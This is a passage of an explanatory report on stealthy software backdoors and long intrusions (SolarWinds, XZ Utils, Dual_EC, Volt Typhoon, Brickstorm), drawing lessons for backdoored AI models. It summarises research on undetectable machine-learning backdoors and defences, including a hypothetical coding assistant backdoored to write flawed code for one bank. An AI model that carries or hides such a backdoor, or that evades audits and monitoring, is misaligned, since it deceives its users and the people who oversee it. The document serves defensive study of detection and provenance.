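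### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software lets organisations monitor their networks. Attackers tampered with Orion during its build, and a remote operator then selected which infected machines to attack. The US government attributes the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The attackers entered SolarWinds's network by September 2019 and first tested whether they could add harmless code to Orion without anyone noticing. CrowdStrike later analysed the program the attackers left on the build server. It waited until the server began to build Orion, replaced one source file with a backdoored version, and restored the original when the build finished. It also checked that the original file was the expected version, because a mismatch could have made the build fail and alerted the developers. A review of SolarWinds's stored source code would not have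 found the backdoor, but an independent build from that code would have produced a program different from the one SolarWinds released.

SolarWinds began distributing the altered software in March 2020. After installation, the backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks, longer than most automated tests would run. It then checked for tools that malware analysts use and stopped if it found any. It checked for security products too, and tried to disable some of them. It also avoided running on SolarWinds's own network, where the developers might have noticed it.

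If these checks found no problem, the backdoor contacted the attackers by looking up an internet address. Such lookups are routine on any network, but these contained the victim's network name in coded form. The attackers could then tell the backdoor to shut down, to keep waiting or to connect to a second server, which they would use to start a real intrusion. They told most copies to do nothing further.

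SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the altered software. In May 2021 it estimated that the attackers had gone on to hack fewer than 100 of them. The White House had given a similar count that February, with nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. SolarWinds's figures count organisations, each of which may have had several affected machines.

One of the chosen victims was FireEye, a security company that then owned Mandiant. FireEye employees used their phones to confirm logins, and in late 2020 its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. The security team asked the employee about it and learned that the phone belonged to an intruder. FireEye traced the intrusion to its Orion server, analyzed the software and found the backdoor. It informed SolarWinds on December 12, about eight and a half months after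 the altered version became available.

The US Justice Department had come close to the same discovery six months earlier. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2023 that in late May 2020 the department noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion. It brought in Mandiant and asked SolarWinds for help, but SolarWinds's engineers found no flaw in their code that would explain the traffic. The investigation ended without an answer, and the department later bought Orion. Monitoring had picked up the attackers' activity, but the investigators did not establish that the software itself was malicious, so they had no warning to give other customers.

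### Hijacked updates for Notepad++

In 2025, attackers hijacked updates for Notepad++, a free text editor, but redirected only certain users to a malicious download, so most users were never infected. Its developer, Don Ho, confirmed in February 2026 that the attackers had broken into the company that hosted the project's website. They could intercept update requests from June 2025 and lost their remaining access in December.

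Ho confirms that the targeting was selective but does not say how many users received the malicious download. Everyone else got the genuine program, so examining their copies could not have revealed the attack. An attacker could likewise serve an altered AI model to particular customers while outside auditors test a clean one.

### How rare the attacks were

The figures for the five operations vary considerably in quality. Only the CCleaner count is close to exact, and it comes from the attackers' own records.

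| Operation | Reached | Attacked | Activation rate | Time to discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, later versions | About 100,000 computers (partial count) | Unknown, perhaps up to 24 controllers (rough estimate) | Up to about 0.02% (rough estimate) | 12 months | Crashes on a customer's computers |
| CCleaner | 2.27 million computers | 40 (records lack 40 hours) | 0.0018% | 4 weeks | Security software that blocked the installer |
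| ASUS updater | 500,000 to over 1 million computers (estimates) | Unknown, with more than 600 addresses targeted | Roughly 0.1% targeted (estimate) | About 7 months | Kaspersky's discovery of the altered updater |
| SolarWinds | Fewer than 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 customers (estimate) | About 0.6% (estimate) | 8.5 months | An unexpected phone registration at FireEye |
| Notepad++ | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 6 months | Reports of intrusions at affected organisations |

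The times are measured from the first known infection or the release of the altered software, but the attackers had usually started work earlier. Undiscovered operations may well have had lower activation rates.

At these rates, examining random copies would seldom have revealed the payload. An investigator picking CCleaner users at random would have needed to inspect about 170,000 computers for a 95% chance of including one that had received the follow-up program. Laboratory testing would have been even less effective, because the laboratory's computers would not have been on the attackers' list.

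SolarWinds shows most clearly how an attack on a well-monitored victim can expose the whole operation. FireEye had staff who would question a single extra phone and had the expertise to trace it back to Orion. FireEye therefore had a high d in the threshold rule, and when the attackers targeted it, they lost access to all the other customers too.

With Stuxnet and CCleaner, by contrast, defenders first noticed the code that ran on every infected machine and only later learned about the payload. That code had to do visible things, such as copying itself to other computers or contacting a server. A backdoored model may have no equivalent, because it recognises its trigger during the same calculations that produce its normal answers. Defenders may therefore depend more on someone noticing the payload itself.

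Once researchers became suspicious of these programs, they could also read them, which they can't do with a model's weights. They identified the targets without seeing an attack, by extracting the ASUS addresses and working out which converters Stuxnet searched for.

### What a communication channel gives away

The CCleaner and SolarWinds attackers chose their victims remotely, so the infected machines had to report back and receive instructions. This let the attackers infect many machines first, see who had installed the software, and decide later whom to attack.

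The channel also gave investigators evidence. Avast found that someone had logged in to the CCleaner server 83 times, mostly on weekdays and at regular hours, which suggested that the operation was somebody's job and hinted at a time zone. The server's database listed every computer that had received the follow-up program, so Avast could warn the companies concerned. In the SolarWinds case, investigators identified affected organisations by decoding the network names in the backdoor's lookups. In both cases, defenders also cut the attackers off by taking over or shutting down the addresses that the backdoors contacted.

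A model triggered by its input, like the bank's coding assistant, doesn't need such a channel, so defenders would have no suspicious traffic to notice and no server from which to recover a list of victims.

Stuxnet is the closest of these cases to such a model. Its makers expected the controllers at Natanz to be cut off from the internet, so they built the whole attack into the worm, which could recognise its target and act without instructions. The drawback was that they had no way to switch off the code on controllers it had already infected, as Langner found. They could still send updates to some Windows computers until August 2010, when Iran blocked the connections to their servers.

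The CCleaner attackers could remove a company from their list when attacking it again became too risky, but a model triggered by a bank's name would keep writing flawed code for the bank even after the bank hired better reviewers. A secret trigger phrase avoids this problem, but it has to be in the model's input, so anyone who records that input would have a copy of the phrase.

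## Gauss, Dual_EC and XZ Utils: backdoors that only a key holder can open

An attacker-only backdoor works only for the holder of a secret cryptographic key, whereas a secret trigger phrase can be reused by anyone who records it. A defender may read all of an attacker-only backdoor's code and still be unable to set it off. Attackers have built conventional backdoors that work this way, and researchers have proved that some machine-learning models can contain attacker-only backdoors too.

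### The encrypted payload in Gauss

Gauss was an espionage program that stole browser passwords, online banking details and information about the computers it infected. Kaspersky found it in June 2012 while searching for programs related to Flame, another espionage tool (Securelist, *Gauss*). The company attributed Gauss to an unnamed state and had recorded more than 2,500 infections since late May (Kaspersky Lab, 2012). One module contained an encrypted payload that Kaspersky could not read.

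Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* describes how Gauss tried to calculate the payload's decryption key from the configuration of each machine it reached, instead of storing the key in the program. It listed the folders where Windows looks for programs, added the names of certain folders under Program Files, and combined the entries in pairs. It then hashed each pair about 10,000 times and compared the result with a stored value. The module stopped if no pair matched. If one did, Gauss hashed that pair again with different added data to produce the key.

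Researchers recovered the hashed addresses in the ASUS updater by guessing, but Kaspersky tried millions of pairs of strings for Gauss without success. It knew only that one of the strings, a folder name, began with an unusual symbol, such as a tilde, or with a letter from a script such as Arabic or Hebrew. With 10,000 candidates for each string, an investigator would have 100 million pairs to test, which takes about a trillion hashes. Graphics cards can do that quickly, so the difficulty is thinking of a folder name that may exist on very few computers.

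Kaspersky published the data and asked outsiders for help. Jens Steube, who wrote the password-cracking program Hashcat, released a free tool to help crack the payload, according to Softpedia's *Hashcat Releases Tool for Cracking Encrypted Payload of the Gauss Malware*. Nobody has publicly reported decrypting it. Kaspersky noted that the payload was large enough to hold code for attacking industrial equipment, like Stuxnet's, but what it does and whether it ever ran remain unknown.

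The design's one weakness is that the key comes from the target machine. The owner could decrypt the payload by running the same calculation on that machine, and a security company could do so if it had the machine's folder names. Investigators who examine other machines learn only that a payload exists.

### Dual_EC's unexplained constant

Encryption software needs numbers that outsiders cannot predict. It usually gets them from a generator, which expands a small secret, called its state, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

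Dual_EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a number, which means adding it to itself that many times, is easy. Working backwards from the result to the number is so hard that much of modern cryptography depends on it. The standard specifies two points, P and Q. If s is the state and x(A) is the first coordinate of a point A, each step of the generator is:

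r = x(sP)

output = x(rQ), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(rP)

Suppose someone knows a number e for which P = eQ. They can take one output and try all 65,536 values of the missing 16 bits, which gives them a short list of candidates for the point rQ. Multiplying the right candidate by e gives e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP, whose first coordinate is the generator's next state. From that state they can calculate every later output. Anyone else would have to solve the hard problem to find e.

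Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented this attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They could not test it on NIST's Q, so they made their own Q from a number they knew. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They noted that NIST had not explained where its Q came from. But they stressed that they did not know whether the designer had e and were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. They suggested generating a new random Q for each use and discarding more of each output.

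According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a site that documents the affair, the cryptography company Certicom knew about the Dual_EC backdoor by 2005, and its patent application describing the attack became public in July 2006. Critics could show that a backdoor was possible but could not prove that anyone held the key. NIST withdrew its recommendation only in September 2013, after a New York Times article based on documents from Edward Snowden strongly implied that the NSA had designed the weakness deliberately.

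### Juniper's replaced constant

In 2008, Juniper Networks added Dual_EC to ScreenOS, the software for its NetScreen devices. Organisations used these devices to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt connections between sites or to remote staff. Juniper generated its own Q and has not explained how. In 2013, it said ScreenOS passed Dual_EC's output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack.

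*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, an independent analysis of dozens of ScreenOS versions, found that this was wrong because a programming error made the software skip the second generator in its default configuration. The device also sends a random value unencrypted when it sets up a connection, and the 2008 release lengthened that value from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper needs at least 26 bytes for the attack to be practical. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS did not notice that the second generator never ran.

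In 2012 someone who had gained access to Juniper's source code replaced its Q with another point. They also changed the stored answer for the generator's self-test so that the test still passed. If the intruders knew the e for their new point, as seems likely, they could decrypt VPN traffic they had recorded. The change would also have locked out anyone who held the key to Juniper's original Q, which shows that a keyed backdoor stays exclusive only as long as nobody else can replace the public value it depends on.

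Juniper announced in December 2015 that an internal code review had found unauthorised code. By then it had been distributing the altered software for more than three years. Researchers who analysed ScreenOS confirmed the attack by installing their own Q on a Juniper device and decrypting its connections from recorded traffic. They concluded that no test of the generator's output could have revealed the change, because the numbers look equally random with either Q.

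The Juniper intruders had much less reason to use their backdoor sparingly than the attackers behind CCleaner or SolarWinds. Their payload was the decryption, which ran on their own computers, so a victim's device behaved the same whether or not they were reading its traffic. The chance of exposure from each use, d in the threshold rule, was close to zero. They risked discovery mainly through the altered constant, which was in the source code regardless of how often they used the backdoor.

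### XZ Utils and the slow logins

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools included in many Linux systems. An account named Jia Tan began sending the project useful changes in late 2021. In 2022 other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, complained about slow progress and pressed the project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, to accept more help. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to change the code and publish releases, and in February 2024 published a release that contained a backdoor.

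The backdoor targeted the program that handles remote logins over SSH, a standard way to administer servers. This program does not need XZ Utils, but Debian and several other Linux distributions modify it in a way that loads the XZ Utils library. The backdoor replaced a function that the program calls when a user logs in with a cryptographic key. The replacement looked for a command hidden in that key and ran the command only if it was signed with the attacker's private key.

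The backdoor contained only the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them, so researchers could read the code without being able to use the backdoor. Each signature was also tied to one server, so someone who recorded a command could not reuse it on another. For ordinary users and testers trying out logins, the login would have worked normally.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, describes in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) how he found the XZ Utils backdoor. He noticed that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time on computers running a pre-release version of Debian. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 because the backdoor was searching the computer's memory for the function it needed to replace. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory.

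The attackers tried to avoid attention. The backdoor did not run if it detected certain debugging tools or if someone started the login program by hand in the usual way. Part of it was only in the release archives, so a reviewer who read the public source code would not have seen how it was activated. After the first version caused Valgrind errors, the attackers released an adjusted second version. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two versions to late February and March 9. Freund published his findings on March 29, about five weeks after the first version was released.

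Few Linux distributions had adopted the altered versions by then, and there are no confirmed cases of anyone using the backdoor. It was still discovered because the slow search ran whenever the login program started, whether or not anyone supplied a command.

### Proofs for models that examiners can only query

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the same ideas to classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that decides loan applications. The company keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

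In their definition, an honest training algorithm produces a classifier h that answers 1 or −1. A dishonest one produces a classifier g and a key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which g(x′) = −g(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish g from h noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

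Goldwasser and colleagues define black-box undetectability, where the examiner can only query the model, and white-box undetectability, where the examiner can also read its weights.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives a black-box construction that works for any classifier. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's answer. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs an input with the private key by changing the input's less important digits. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, as nearly all cryptography does. These are functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse.

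No efficient examiner can find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. Seeing earlier attacks does not help them create a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. An examiner who has the weights still cannot trigger the backdoor, but may be able to see that the model contains a signature checker. They would then be in the same position as the researchers who read the XZ Utils code.

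Retraining may not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights during training, leaves it unchanged. But this could expose the tampering, because a customer who tried to retrain the whole network for a new task would find that training had no effect.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) implemented a working signature-based backdoor for image classification. But checking signatures added considerable computation, and the scheme required that examiners have only black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a large network could hold a signature checker with little overhead, so an examiner could not count on noticing a delay like the one in XZ Utils.

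The black-box result is more relevant to a large commercial model that outsiders can only query. It shows that even a very thorough black-box audit can be useless against a keyed backdoor, though the victim may still notice the attack once the backdoor is used. If the attacker gets a bad loan approved, for example, the bank can notice that the borrower doesn't repay it, and its records will contain the altered application.

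### Proofs for models that examiners can read

The white-box construction uses Random Fourier Features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The trainer gives that layer random weights and trains only the output layer. The attacker follows this procedure on the correct data, except that the hidden layer's weights come from a distribution that looks random to anyone without the key but contains a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every value the hidden layer produces, which reverses the classifier's answer.

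Finding the pattern would require solving certain lattice problems, which are also the basis of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of one-layer network, which relies on a different problem being hard to solve. In both cases, the examiner can have all the weights and training data and still be unable to detect the backdoor efficiently.

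This backdoor is much less secure once the attacker uses it. The attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who obtains an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Investigators could then search records for other uses of the key. The attacker would therefore have a strong reason to use this backdoor rarely, but could use a signature-based backdoor more often without revealing its key.

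The key also does not necessarily give its holder an ability that others lack. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that Goldwasser and colleagues did not check whether outsiders could fool the same classifier without a key. Outsiders can fool the lattice-based version, using changes to the input that work even better than the attacker's.

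The white-box proof is also far from covering large language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution defines precisely what a clean model looks like. A language model has many layers, and nobody can describe the effect of training on their weights so exactly. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors that attackers plant with poisoned data, which may leave traces that scanners can find.

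Kalavasis and colleagues later extended the proofs to arbitrary neural networks and to language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no efficient examiner can tell apart two that behave identically. The technique is still too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the proof requires clean models to contain obfuscated programs too, and ordinary models don't contain them. In 2024 Draguns and colleagues built language-model backdoors that no efficient search can trigger, even with access to the weights, though *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that these backdoors are not fully undetectable to a white-box examiner.

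Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for some networks with many layers. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, so even an examiner with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether a model contains it. The attacker plants a secret list of numbers, z, such that for any input x, the model gives almost the same output for x and x + z. This could make a recognition system treat two very different inputs as the same. Honestly trained models of this type also have such pairs, so finding one would not show that an attacker had planted it. Without z, nobody can find such a pair efficiently if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

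The proof has three conditions:

- The first layer consists of fixed random weights and compresses n input numbers into a smaller number, m.
- The later layers cannot greatly magnify or shrink the difference between two inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

If a model's first layer compresses n numbers into m, the difference between backdoored and clean models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. For a layer that compresses a million numbers into 10,000, this limit is 0.1. An examiner shown a clean or a backdoored model with equal probability could then identify it correctly at most 55% of the time. The attacker's advantage over outsiders grows with 2^(n/m), so strong compression makes the backdoor both harder to detect and more powerful.

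Bogdanov and colleagues also tried the method in a basic demonstration on a small network, using pictures of clothing. They altered a picture of an ankle boot so that the model's internal description of it stayed closer to the original's than to another ankle boot's. Large language models normally train their first layer instead of leaving it random, so they don't meet the first condition. The result also concerns nearly identical outputs for different inputs, which is not what an attacker needs to make a coding assistant write flawed code.

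### When a defender can recognise a trigger

All these proofs concern an examiner who has to judge the model as a whole. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, give the defender an easier task. They ask whether a defender, given a particular input, can tell if it is a trigger. A company could run such a check on each request as it arrives.

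They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function f that answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. The trigger is a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

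The defender has a chance of detecting the backdoor only if the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can use the model's ordinary behaviour to predict how it should answer the suspicious input. They take a random sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs, which will usually include none of those the attacker changed, and train a predictor on the model's answers. They repeat this with new samples to train more predictors. If most of the predictions for the suspicious input differ from the model's actual answer, the defender flags the input as a trigger.

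A rarer backdoor is easier to catch in this game, although it is harder to catch in ordinary testing. A smaller ε lets the defender take larger samples without including altered answers, which makes the predictors more accurate.

The defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the function class, a measure of flexibility equal to the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If the VC dimension is 1,000, the defender does very well against a backdoor that affects one input in a million, but may do no better than guessing against one that affects one in a thousand.

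The VC dimension of a large neural network can exceed its number of weights, so the guarantee for a model with ten billion weights would apply only to backdoors that activate on far fewer than one input in ten billion. The backdoor in the bank's coding assistant activates once in two million requests, which would be too often for the guarantee to apply. A defender might still do better in practice, because the guarantee has to cover the worst function the attacker could choose.

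Limited computing power makes defence harder, but Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can still win efficiently whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. They also give a fast defence for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check whether an input leads to an unusually long series of questions, because a change that affects very few inputs must be deep in the tree.

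If one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size. The attacker starts with an obfuscated program whose answers look random, so the defender cannot predict the correct answer to the trigger from other answers. The attacker then reverses the answer to the trigger and obfuscates the program again to hide the change. Language models are much more predictable than such a program, and no one has shown that ordinary training produces anything similar, so a defence could still exist for the models that companies train.

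A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. If the attacker's changes to an input are much smaller than the noise, they have no effect. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes.

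### Checking where the numbers came from

The proofs limit what an examiner can learn from a model's answers or weights, but Freund, Shumow and Ferguson used other evidence and didn't need the attacker's key. Freund relied on slow logins and a release that differed from its source code, while Shumow and Ferguson relied on a constant with no stated origin. But this evidence came from readable software and a published standard, and an AI company may not give outsiders its weights or a record of how it made them.

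An unexplained constant can also be innocent. In 2000 NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, including P-256, the curve Juniper used with Dual_EC. The NSA had generated the curves by hashing starting values called seeds, but did not say where the seeds came from. Some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best-known explanation, in which the NSA employee Jerry Solinas produced the seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

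In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found where the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from. They came from a standard random number generator that someone had started with the current time. Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) by writing a program that reproduces the seeds. The seed for P-256, for example, came from a run started on August 16, 1997.

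The discovery means the NSA had very little freedom to choose a weak curve. Even if it could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from that second, it had only about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. One proposed way of hiding a weakness needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. Valsorda concludes that 30 bits are too few for any backdoor that only the NSA could use.

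The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no convincing reason why the agency skipped the others. The 30-bit estimate already allows for this. The NSA could still have selected a curve with a weakness common enough to turn up in a billion attempts, but cryptographers have found no such weakness in more than 25 years.

The same kind of check could expose some backdoors in AI models. The white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues both depend on the attacker controlling the random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, that the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or that several independent servers could generate them together. A trainer could also generate the starting weights from a short published seed with a standard generator, so that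 anyone could recreate and check them. This would leave an attacker little freedom to hide a pattern in those weights, but it would not prevent them from poisoning the training data or editing the model afterwards.

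## Storm-0558, Volt Typhoon and Brickstorm: how long intrusions were found

Defenders who cannot find a backdoor by examining a product may still catch the attacker using it, if they keep records of what happens on their systems. Storm-0558 and Volt Typhoon are hacking groups that investigators link to the Chinese government, and Brickstorm is a backdoor that another group with suspected links to China has used. The intrusions went unnoticed for about a month to more than five years. Victims often could not learn when an intrusion had started or what the attackers had taken, because records were missing.

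### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

When someone logs in to an online email account, the service issues a token, a piece of data that proves who they are in later requests. The service signs each token with a secret key so that it can reject forgeries. By May 2023 Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, the key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens meant that it also worked for company and government accounts. The group could therefore read essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

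The group opened very few of them. Microsoft counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes the attackers weighed the information they wanted against the chance of detection. The Board thinks they also prioritised valuable information that would soon go out of date, since the US secretary of state was about to visit Beijing. This fits the threshold rule, since the key was very valuable as long as nobody knew about it.

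The State Department discovered the intrusion. Its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems on June 15, and the next day a rule they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records access to mailboxes. The staff had worked out which applications normally opened the department's mailboxes and how, and the rule flagged anything different. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

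Storm-0558 had first entered email accounts a month earlier, on May 15, and Microsoft had not noticed. Microsoft at first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or infected someone's device, and did not discover until June 26 that they were forging tokens. It then examined 46 theories about how they got the key, but had confirmed none when the Board finished its review. Storm-0558 had also broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. If the group took the key then, as Microsoft suspects but cannot prove, it may have waited almost two years before the first known use.

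### Why the other victims had no records

Microsoft provided the MailItemsAccessed log only to customers who paid for a premium licence, and few if any of the other victims had one. Microsoft switched the log on for the victims it identified, but it had never collected entries for the period before that.

The US Commerce Department therefore depended on Microsoft for its account of the attack. Microsoft first gave June 21 as the date the attackers entered, but audit logs it supplied later dated the first access to June 6. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft's early advice wrongly suggested that the attackers were stealing tokens from them.

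US government investigators reproduced the attackers' method of copying email and concluded that it always created MailItemsAccessed log entries. Every victim could therefore have had evidence of the intrusion, but almost none had paid for the licence needed to keep these entries. The licence alone would not have been enough, though. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations studied the log in detail because it is so large, and the State Department based its detection rules on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access.

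One well-monitored victim exposed the attacks on all the others, as FireEye had in the SolarWinds operation. The attackers had used the same key for every victim, so they lost access to all of them when Microsoft revoked it. Microsoft saw them turn to phishing almost immediately.

### Volt Typhoon's years of quiet access

Volt Typhoon broke into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint advisory by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other US and allied agencies, reports signs that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. The group's targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage, so the agencies have high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a future crisis or war.

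The group mostly avoided malware. It typically entered through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a router or firewall, and then obtained an administrator's password. From then on it logged in as that administrator and used tools already on the victim's computers, which security specialists call living off the land. In some cases it may have avoided logging in outside working hours, when the activity would have looked odd. It also deleted selected log entries. Investigators had few of the usual indicators of compromise to search for, because the group often left no malicious file and used the same tools as the victim's own staff.

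After gaining access, the attackers did little except explore the network and keep their passwords up to date. At one victim, they probably copied the central password database from three servers over four years. A defender who watched only for sabotage would have missed them, because they had not yet disrupted anything. Keeping their passwords up to date left more evidence. For example, copying the password database can create entries in a Windows application log, which usually keeps them longer than the security log does.

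A backdoored AI model needs no such upkeep while it is in use. The attacker may have to plant the backdoor again when the developer trains a new model, which would give defenders a comparable chance to notice.

### How investigators found Volt Typhoon

Tom Burt, who oversaw Microsoft's threat intelligence unit, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop (2023) that Microsoft's analysts found the group's code while investigating an intrusion that affected a US port. They then traced it to other networks.

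Many victims learned of the intrusion from someone else. The American Public Power Association describes one case at the Littleton Electric Light and Water Department, a small utility in Massachusetts. In November 2023 the FBI called the utility's manager, Nick Lawler, and told him it was one of about 200 victims. Lawler suspected a scam and remained doubtful even after checking the caller's identity with the local FBI office. Federal agents arrived the following Monday.

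The utility had installed sensors on its industrial equipment a month or two before the call. The sensors helped confirm the intrusion and locate the attackers, but Lawler first heard of it from the FBI. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* takes the length of the intrusion from a case study by Dragos, a security company whose products the utility was installing at the time. Dragos has a commercial interest in how the intrusion is described, though the utility also said the sensors were useful.

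### Baselines of normal behaviour

To detect attackers who use legitimate tools, the agencies advise defenders to establish a baseline, a record of which programs, accounts and network traffic are normal. Defenders can then notice when, for example, an account starts using an administrator's tool it has never used before. In a companion guide, CISA (2024) and its partners recommend automating the comparison, because a small amount of malicious activity is hard to pick out of very large logs. They also recommend sending copies of the logs to a central store that nobody can alter, so that an intruder who deletes entries on one machine does not destroy the evidence.

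A baseline can fail if the intrusion began before the baseline was recorded. An organisation that started recording normal behaviour in the fourth year of an intrusion would have recorded the intruder's logins as normal. Likewise, if a company has only ever used the backdoored version of a coding assistant, its records of the assistant's error rate already include the planted errors. For comparison, it would need error rates from another model, or from customers the attacker has no interest in.

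### Brickstorm on devices without monitoring

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Google's security company Mandiant had investigated since March 2025, mainly at law firms, technology companies and firms that provide software or services to other businesses. The intrusions went undetected for an average of 393 days.

Most companies install monitoring software on staff computers and ordinary servers. It does not run on many appliances, which are specialised devices such as firewalls and the systems that manage virtual machines. Companies often leave appliances off their inventories and do not collect their logs. The attackers installed Brickstorm on these appliances. From the management system, they could copy a virtual machine that held the company's passwords and read the copy's files without switching it on. The original may well have had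 security software, but the software in the copy never started.

At one victim, the attackers responded to the investigation by installing a new copy of Brickstorm and setting it not to contact their server until a date months away. An investigator who saw no suspicious traffic for a few weeks could easily have concluded that the attackers were gone.

In many cases the intrusion had lasted longer than the victim kept its logs, so investigators could not establish how it started. Kutscher notes that companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, which would leave no record of the first 303 days of a 393-day intrusion. The attackers had sometimes removed Brickstorm, and in those cases investigators found it only by scanning old backups of the affected machines.

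CISA (2025) analysed 11 samples of the Brickstorm malware and described an organisation that attackers had entered in April 2024. Cyber Security News reports that the malware gave them access for about 17 months, until September 2025.

Yoder and colleagues found no case in which the Brickstorm attackers reused a malware sample or the name of a control server at another victim, so investigators could not find more victims by searching for a server name from one victim's logs. The attackers therefore risked losing access to only one victim at a time, whereas Storm-0558 lost all its access when Microsoft revoked one key.

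### What dwell-time figures leave out

The median dwell time of 14 days in Mandiant's latest annual figures seems hard to reconcile with intrusions that lasted for years because the two figures measure different things.

| Intrusions | Duration | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| All that Mandiant investigated in 2025 | 14 days | Median |
| Espionage cases among them | 122 days | Median |
| Storm-0558's access to email, until the State Department noticed | 1 month | One operation |
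| Volt Typhoon at the Littleton utility | 300 days | One victim |
| Brickstorm | 393 days | Mean |
| Volt Typhoon in some networks | At least 5 years | Longest known cases |

A median is the middle value when cases are ordered by length, so the most common kind of case largely determines it. Mandiant classed 41% of the hacking groups it observed in 2025 as financially motivated and 16% as espionage groups. Suppose that 16 of 100 investigations concern espionage and that the other 84 intrusions were all shorter. The median lies between the 50th and 51st shortest cases, neither of which is espionage, so it would be the same whether the 16 espionage intrusions lasted four months or ten years. Mandiant's percentages count groups, not investigations, but the same holds whenever long cases are a small minority.

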